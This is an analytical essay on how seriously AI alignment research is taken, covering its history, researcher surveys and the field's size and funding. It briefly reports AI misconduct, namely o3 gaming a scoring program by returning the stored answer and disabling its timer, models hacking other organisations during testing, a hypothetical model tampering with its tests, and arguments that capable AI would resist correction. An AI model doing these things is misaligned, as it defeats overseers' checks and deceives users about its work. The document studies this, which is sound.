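# Is AI alignment research taken seriously? Belief, resources, decisions and law while AI capabilities advance

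## What taking alignment research seriously would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and of keeping it under human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats alignment as a system's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. No one yet knows how to produce that propensity reliably. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects admissions of this from leaders of the companies that train the most capable models, including that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

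The same companies keep building stronger models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and raised serious unresolved safety questions about AI systems that help build their own successors. Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Warnings and advances have come together like this for years. It is therefore fair to ask whether anyone takes alignment research seriously, but the answer depends a good deal on who is meant and what "seriously" covers.

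### Alignment, capabilities and safety

A small programming task shows what alignment researchers worry about. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a short program that runs on a graphics chip (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). A scoring program would compare the kernel's output with the correct answer and time how long it took. The code that o3 wrote found the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and switched off the mechanism the scorer used to measure running time. The kernel therefore passed the test as correct and almost infinitely fast, but the user still did not have a fast kernel.

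When the testers asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so misunderstanding does not explain this behaviour. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real-world consequences. METR considered the behaviour fairly benign, because o3 described its tricks openly and they were easy to spot. It was also rare on one broad set of tasks (0.7% of runs), though on one task from another set it appeared in every run. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. Newer models still do it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model in the study tried to get hold of the answers to hard problems rather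 than work them out.

Capabilities are what a model can do, whatever its aims. o3 showed capability in finding the hidden answer, which took real programming skill. Companies raise capabilities largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training. Most of the computing power used to build a model goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns patterns from a vast body of text and other data. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how the model behaves, often by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. In these stages, alignment work is hard to separate from capability work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to direct and also easier to sell. Reward hacking annoys customers, and METR notes that developers have a financial reason to stop it. A company that works hard on the problem may therefore be worried about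 losing control of AI or about losing revenue.

AI safety includes alignment, but also misuse, security and the testing of dangerous abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of an international meeting that May, updated its research agenda to reflect more capable autonomous agents and growing misuse. Two disclosures by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, show the difference between misuse and alignment. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is misuse, because the danger comes from a model obeying its user. ABC7 also reported that three Anthropic models had hacked into other organisations during testing in July. Those models acted beyond their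 task, which is an alignment problem, although some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

Some specialists also distinguish alignment from control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned one under control. Whether any measures would be sufficient for a highly capable system is disputed. Alignment research in the broad sense includes work on both alignment and control.

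### Whose seriousness is in question

Five groups matter, with very different powers. Academic researchers decide what to study, whom to hire and which papers deserve attention. Engineers at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models, build the systems and can object or resign. Executives set budgets and release dates. Legislators can bind companies against their will. Officials in ministries, regulators and testing institutes apply the rules and advise on new ones.

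Talking about what "the labs" think can obscure the difference between engineers and executives. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop rest with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of a company's safety rules. An engineer may be deeply worried and have no say over a launch. Professors have no say either, so it would be unreasonable to judge how seriously they take alignment by whether they have delayed a product.

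### From a radio talk to a research programme

The concern is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told listeners to a BBC radio discussion programme that they should expect machines to take control eventually. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how this could happen. His example was a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener argued that such machines can escape their makers' effective control without any ill will, because they act faster than people can follow and the damage may be done by the time anyone understands a mistake. People therefore have to make sure beforehand that the goal they build into the machine is what they truly want and not "merely a colorful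 imitation of it".

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles. He also warned that a machine that learned to fight from a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points while losing the country. In both the bottle factory and the o3 kernel example, the machine meets the stated target, but the target is a poor substitute for what the owner wanted.

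Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from the programmer's rules. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting later on Wiener's papers, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation. Wiener's argument did not depend on magic, which Samuel was right to rule out. The factory owner's own instruction causes the ruin, and Wiener was describing exactly the kind of subsidiary intention that follows from a bad instruction. Even so, the episode set a pattern in which the engineers who know a machine best think warnings about it are overblown.

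The worry reached a much larger public in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people, if it had a slightly wrong goal, would have reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from reaching that goal. Many people in machine learning found this hard to connect with the systems they worked on.

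*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out safety research problems without relying on superintelligence. The researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could lead to speculation without precision. They focused on accidents, in which a designer has one objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It has to learn to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, although its owners cannot check every decision. It should try new ways of mopping without putting the wet mop in an electrical socket, and it should notice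 when habits from the office become dangerous on a factory floor. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments that researchers could run at the time.

This translation made the field much more respectable. Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) described the list as a commonly cited taxonomy and checked three of its problems against real cases to see what it had left out. Dario Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it. The translation also made the field harder to judge, because a researcher could now work on reward hacking for an entire career without believing that AI threatens anyone's survival. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca).

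### Five things "seriously" can mean

*Belief* is the simplest of them: a person thinks it a real possibility that advanced AI will escape human control and do enormous harm. Good evidence of belief is an estimate that specifies the harm and the period, and that the person gives as readily in an anonymous survey as in public. A costly signal is better evidence, meaning a sacrifice an insincere person would not make, such as giving up valuable shares in order to speak freely. Headline odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because a "catastrophe" could be a terrorist's engineered virus as well as a machine beyond control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

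People can be optimistic about alignment and still take it seriously. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job, thinking that current methods would be enough. Optimists point out that pretraining on human writing gives models a grasp of human values that researchers once feared they would have to instil by trial and error, and that gradual progress lets developers learn from failures. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, shares much of this optimism but still titled a post *Alignment is not solved*. Transformer reports Leike's view that today's models are not yet really superhuman, so the hardest part is still to come. All three have plainly thought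 about the problem, but someone who has never considered it could give the same estimate as Dalrymple.

*Professional standing* is the respect that alignment research receives as research, whether or not people believe in the danger. It shows when specialists in other branches of machine learning build on alignment results or bother to refute them, when departments hire for the subject, and when a talented engineer can move into it without losing status. The word "safety" in a paper's title is much weaker evidence, because some work under that label mainly makes models more capable, a practice critics call safetywashing. Someone can think talk of extinction is silly and still admire the work on reward hacking, or fear extinction and think most alignment papers are useless.

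*Resources* are money, staff and computing power. The relevant measure is the share that goes to alignment compared with the share that goes to capabilities, with a clear account of what each category includes. A large alignment budget can mislead, because the company may be spending fifty times as much on capabilities. A "safety" headcount can also mislead if it is made up mostly of people who filter abusive requests or guard the servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers the more demanding standard that safety research should keep pace with advances in capabilities, which it may fail to do even if its budget grows every year.

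*Development decisions* are harder to observe from outside. The relevant evidence would be a release that a company postponed, restricted or cancelled because of an alignment problem, to its own disadvantage. A published safety policy is only a promise about such decisions, and a test report published on launch day may not have influenced the launch. Delays can also have other causes, such as a shortage of chips or a product that does not work. A company that has had no delays may have had no alarming results. To judge it, one would need to know which result would have stopped a release and who had the authority to act on that result.

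*Law* means binding, enforced duties on developers that address the loss of control over AI. Speeches, hearings, summits and voluntary pledges require less commitment. A statute on deepfakes may be excellent law without addressing alignment. Corporate support for regulation also needs careful scrutiny, since a New York legislator told Axios that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Legislators who hold back are not always indifferent, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may pass useless rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

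### One invented company

Staff at Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier company, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% when answering anonymously. The company spends a tenth of its budget on safety and has never delayed a release.

Larkfield meets the test of belief. Its staff had no audience to impress, and their figure of 10% is within the range that prominent researchers give. It seems to do decently on resources too, but little of its safety budget may go to alignment research. Suppose the total budget is $5 billion and safety gets a tenth of it, or $500 million. If $300 million of that pays for security and filters against misuse, and $100 million for tests of dangerous abilities, alignment research gets the remaining $100 million, or 2% of the total. The company can still truthfully say that it spends a tenth of its budget on safety. We can't judge the alignment team's professional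 standing from these facts. It may be the most admired group in the company, or it may be well paid while nobody working on capabilities reads its reports.

Larkfield fails on development decisions, though its executives could argue that the 10% refers to future models and that every model so far passed its tests in time. That defence is reasonable if they can point to a threshold, fixed in advance, that would have halted a launch. If they cannot, neither the worry nor the $500 million has visibly affected what the company releases. The description does not include any evidence about law. Larkfield cannot legislate, so it should be judged on which bills it lobbies for, and legislators should be judged separately on their own records.

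A rival to Larkfield might have engineers who put the risk at one in a thousand, yet hold back a coding model for three months because it keeps tampering with its tests. The rival does worse than Larkfield on belief but looks better on decisions. How much better depends on why the tampering led to a delay. Customers dislike a model that tampers with tests, so the rival might have delayed it just as long for commercial reasons.

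## What surveys of AI researchers show

Belief is the easiest of the five to study, because researchers will often state their views anonymously. In one large survey, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) as their biggest worry about AI. In a smaller survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both figures are accurate. They differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions, and partly because different people replied.

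### Naming a worry, agreeing with a statement

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024 the team, social scientists at University College London, sent survey invitations to 99,516 of the people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020. They analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, placing an answer in up to three if it covered several subjects. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers and existential risk in 3.4%.

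The 78% comes from a different source, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Two thirds of respondents were academics, and most invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, including one that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreement with that statement is 78% in the abstract and 77% in the results table.

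The same person can give both answers. A computer vision researcher might worry most that fake videos will undermine elections, and also think that the field should guard against catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues would count this person under misinformation, while Field would include them in the 78%. Because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for the single greatest worry, a researcher who ranks extinction second adds nothing to the 3%. Researchers can agree with Field's statement even if other things worry them more. The statement also covers catastrophes of every kind, and people can think that their profession ought to be concerned without being worried themselves.

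Field's table shows how shallow that agreement can be. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and 42% of respondents agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least 19% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, assuming that nearly everyone rated both. Similarly, at least a fifth thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks. The 78% shows that few experts regard the subject as improper, but it is much weaker evidence of how many are worried.

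A more recent study shows the same contrast between the two kinds of question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, many of them specialists in policy or law. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The experts estimated a chance of about 17% that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. But when they had to choose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, misalignment was not among the five chosen most often. Only 26.8% of the experts chose the most common concern, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

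The 17% figure is not comparable to estimates of extinction. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so a bad cyberattack might qualify. The experts also estimated the likelihood only of risks within their own expertise, but chose their top three from the whole list. Some of the gap may therefore reflect specialists thinking their own subject is more dangerous than other experts do.

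### Counting the alignment answers again

The 3% is also a problem because the coding scheme separates worries that an alignment researcher would treat as one. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" was coded as existential risk, while an answer about trusting AI with important decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests was coded as alignment and control. There were separate codes for unspecified safety (1.6%) and for disempowerment, meaning that people lose their agency as AI systems become more able (1.0%).

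The four codes add up to 3.4 + 4.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 10.0%, so at most 10.0% of people named a worry of this kind. The true share may be lower because one answer could carry several codes. For example, an answer saying that an uncontrollable AI would wipe out humanity might be counted under both existential risk and alignment. The minimum is 4.0%, the share of the largest code, which would be right only if every answer in the other three also carried that one. Between about 150 and 370 of the 3,718 people therefore named such a worry.

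Another group of codes in the paper hints at where in that range the true figure lies. The codes for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but the team reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so double counting inflated the sum by about 7%. With the same overlap, the alignment group would come to a little above 9%. The real figure could well be lower, because extinction and loss of control probably occur together in one answer more often than overuse and malicious use do.

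"Black box" answers, about AI systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, make up another 3.8% and could also be counted as alignment concerns, since many alignment researchers work on that problem. But so do people who only want a medical program to explain its diagnosis, and adding every related concern would make the group too broad to be meaningful. If the alignment codes are grouped together, the codes for harmful or careless use should be too, which makes the comparison at most 10% against nearly 25%. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, but their headline figure understates the concern about alignment, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

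They go further and read the result as support for seeing AI as "normal technology", but answers to this question are not enough to support that reading. A researcher may worry most about misinformation because it is happening now, and still give extinction a 10% chance.

### Asking for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey for AI Impacts, a research group that has run the survey since 2016. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people answered. Each respondent imagined that machines had come to do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least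 10%.

Respondents also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

| Question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

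The question in the middle row adds a few words to the one in the top row, and its median answer is twice as high. The two medians can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Respondents were assigned to questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

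Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The people who gave the tiny estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that a person who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to write 5%. That is a fair point about the median, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have answered after seeing those examples.

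Survey answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts called LEAP, reported a 23% chance of a rapid-progress scenario. Panel members had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that such a scenario had come about. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 forum post.

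O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey more fundamentally. They say that it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it, and that asking for a probability leaves no room for other ways of thinking about harm. AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. None of this answers the objection to the survey's framing, and the last result slightly strengthens it, because people who had barely considered the matter gave a number only because they were asked for one.

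AI Impacts acknowledges that its respondents gave contradictory answers to differently worded questions, and that it is unclear how many had literal extinction in mind. The median of 5% suggests that a typical researcher does not rule out disaster, but it is poor evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

Most researchers who give such numbers are not pessimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group still put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of their respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the general public.

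The AI Impacts survey's most informative questions about alignment have attracted much less attention than its extinction odds. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system will do exactly what it is asked, even when that differs from what people really wanted. This is a modern version of Wiener's warning about the bottle factory. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But on the whole, they did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

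Seventy per cent also said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016. The question defined such research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, which excludes much of what companies call safety. But only 35% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 39% chose faster progress and 27% the current pace. Fifty-five per cent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, a view similar to the one in Samuel's reply to Wiener.

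### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

To understand why people with similar training disagree so much, Field examined which of the nine statements people tended to agree with together, and found two clusters of opinion. The first sees AI as a controllable tool. People who lean this way tend to think that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They want AGI sooner. The second cluster sees AI as an agent that may escape control, more like a new species than software. People who lean this way expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation, and they want researchers to attend to catastrophic risks.

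Field found these clusters of beliefs by linking any two answers that correlated at 0.25 or more. The clusters do not divide the 111 respondents into two camps, and many respondents must fall between them, but they do help explain the disagreement. On the off-switch question, respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. The two sides may be picturing different machines rather than weighing the same danger differently.

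Other surveys support the idea that the disagreement is partly about what AI will become. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Among O'Donovan's own respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also keener to see AI developed as quickly as possible, which fits poorly with Field's clusters, where support for fast development went with seeing AI as a tool. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so some of these respondents may have been thinking of a very capable tool.

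*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Twenty of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility.

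Field's 2025 survey offers another explanation for the scepticism, which is that many experts do not know the alignment literature. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the expectation that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Bostrom's argument that a machine would resist correction rests on this expectation. Field states in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.

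The gap is real, but specialised vocabulary is a hard test for anyone. In the same sample, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields and 43% of empirical risk minimisation, both standard topics in machine learning. Field also calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the data do not support this. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group contained only about 25 people, so the 15% is about four of them. It is also unclear which comes first, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it.

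If scepticism came mainly from ignorance, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. Field tested this by randomly giving respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings and one an ordinary magazine article for comparison. None had a clear effect. Conversation may work better. In 2022 Vael Gates held 97 interviews in which AI researchers heard and responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, and 51% later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interview, unlike a printed text, lets a sceptic raise an objection and hear a reply. But it also makes it awkward to tell the interviewer afterwards that it had no effect, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry.

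A poll at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 gave similar results, though most of the audience came from outside AI research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 people before and after an hour's talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. An event like this can evidently change newcomers' views, but there is much less evidence that it can change settled ones.

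### Who replied, and when

| Survey | Fielded | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 experts, mostly academics | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77–78% agree |
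| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, in interviews | Is automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks? | 20 of 25 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts in several fields | Chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 | About 17% |

Most people invited to take these surveys do not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished, and 4,260 (4.3%) remained after the team removed those who had not ticked the consent box. AI Impacts contrasts the 4.3% figure with its own response rate of 15%. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and 14% of the researchers whom Field and colleagues approached agreed to an interview.

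A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like those who don't. Nobody can check this directly, but it helps that the two largest surveys agree where their questions overlap, even though their organisers had opposite leanings. O'Donovan and colleagues think the debate pays too much attention to extinction, while AI Impacts has ties to the community that fears it. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven by extreme concern. Disinformation was also among the three harms that O'Donovan's respondents ticked most often on a list. The finding that alignment is the main worry of only a minority of researchers therefore seems reliable.

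Self-selection biases a survey far more when people take part because of its topic, and quoting such groups as "AI experts" produces alarming risk estimates. The Harvard audience answered almost the same extinction question as the AI Impacts respondents, with an added instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median before the talk was 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. In a 2025 forecasting survey run by AI Digest, three quarters of the participants gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community.

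The 20 out of 25 result is the weakest in the table by this standard. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They say that the sample was not random. The interviews are useful for understanding the reasons people gave, but not for estimating how many researchers agree.

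Most of the agreement behind Field's 78% came from outside the AI safety field. Safety researchers, whom Field reached through a fellowship programme, made up only 9% of the sample. On the statement about catastrophic risks, academics averaged 3.95 out of 5 and industry respondents 3.71.

The surveys are weakest on the people who build the most capable models. University researchers dominate O'Donovan's and Field's samples, and AI Impacts found that people from industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. The interviews suggest that researchers at frontier companies take recursive self-improvement more seriously than academics do, but O'Donovan's respondents from firms were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much about AI. "Firms" covers any business with an AI team, and an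 engineer at an insurance company may have little in common with one who trains frontier models. What staff at frontier companies say and do is better evidence about those companies than any of these surveys.

Both large surveys also predate the AI agents that now do much of a programmer's work. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said it would publish the results, but its latest published figures are from 2023. The newer studies in the table are smaller or draw on a wider mix of professions. The 2023 respondents also badly underestimated some AI progress. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, so in the 2040s at the earliest. Axios has since reported that an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026.

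The last time AI Impacts could measure a change in researchers' concern about AI, they had become less worried. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, respondents moved their forecast for when machines would outdo people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and support for giving safety research more priority barely changed, going from 68% to 70%.

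## The field's size, funding and standing among researchers

In the last AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Many have since started doing some themselves. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% by 2026. Staff and funding have grown too. However, the field can look several times larger under a broad definition of safety than under a strict one.

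### Papers at the leading conferences

These shares come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers that the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. It doesn't include NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Most of the growth in safety came after 2023. The conferences accepted 101 safety papers that year, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026.

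The class is a broad one. It includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and defences against inputs designed to fool it. The analysis gives a count for each subject, so one can start with the work closest to the problem of losing control and add the rest step by step:

| What counts as safety | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all papers |
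|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, monitoring, deception, control and closely related work | 292 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus alignment training | 749 | 1.3% |
| The same, plus interpretability | 1,406 | 2.5% |
| Everything in the safety class | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The strictest count is an eighth of the broadest. If the mix of subjects had stayed constant, the strictest count would be about 1% of papers in 2026. The true figure may be higher, because work on deception and monitoring hardly existed in the early years. The share is larger under a still broader definition that includes reliability. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%. Their total covers only generative AI, which leaves out much of machine learning.

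Who writes the papers matters more for professional standing. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the share much. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated field, who chose the subject without funding from a safety charity. Their papers also passed review at conferences that reject at least 70% of submissions.

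Some of these researchers may simply have adopted a fashionable label. The language model processed only titles and abstracts, and it did not assess whether a paper bears on catastrophic risk. The analysis found only nine papers in eight years on control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned. But it leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where specialists in such subjects often publish.

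### How many people work on it

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, up from 100. These totals are sums of rough staff estimates for about 115 organisations, and some estimates are clearly wrong. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with ten technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25, though a staff member there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's topics concern advanced AI.

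The bigger problem is that the list covers organisations rather than people, so it leaves out, for example, a professor who spends half the week on alignment and half on making language models faster. About 800 of the safety papers in 2026 had no detectable link to a safety organisation, and most machine learning papers have several authors. Far more than 600 people must therefore do some safety research, although few of them do it full-time.

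The best-known count of safety staff at the frontier companies is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of the safety staff and xAI had two or three.

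Olson's tally does not define a safety job, and alignment researchers, red-teamers, moderators and policy staff do very different work. The 2025 list of organisations includes only technical safety teams, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those 85 people would be 0.8% of the same workforce of 11,000. For OpenAI alone, the two counts differ by a factor of 13. Hiring between the two dates explains some of this, and the lower numbers are probably too low, but most of the gap must come from the definition. The 11,000 is also an awkward denominator because it includes salespeople, lawyers and scientists who have nothing to do with frontier models.

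Counting what the companies publish works even less well. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to their reputations. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched. They also noted that companies keep most of their work on language model capabilities secret, so their publications overstate the share of their research devoted to safety.

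### Money from philanthropists and governments

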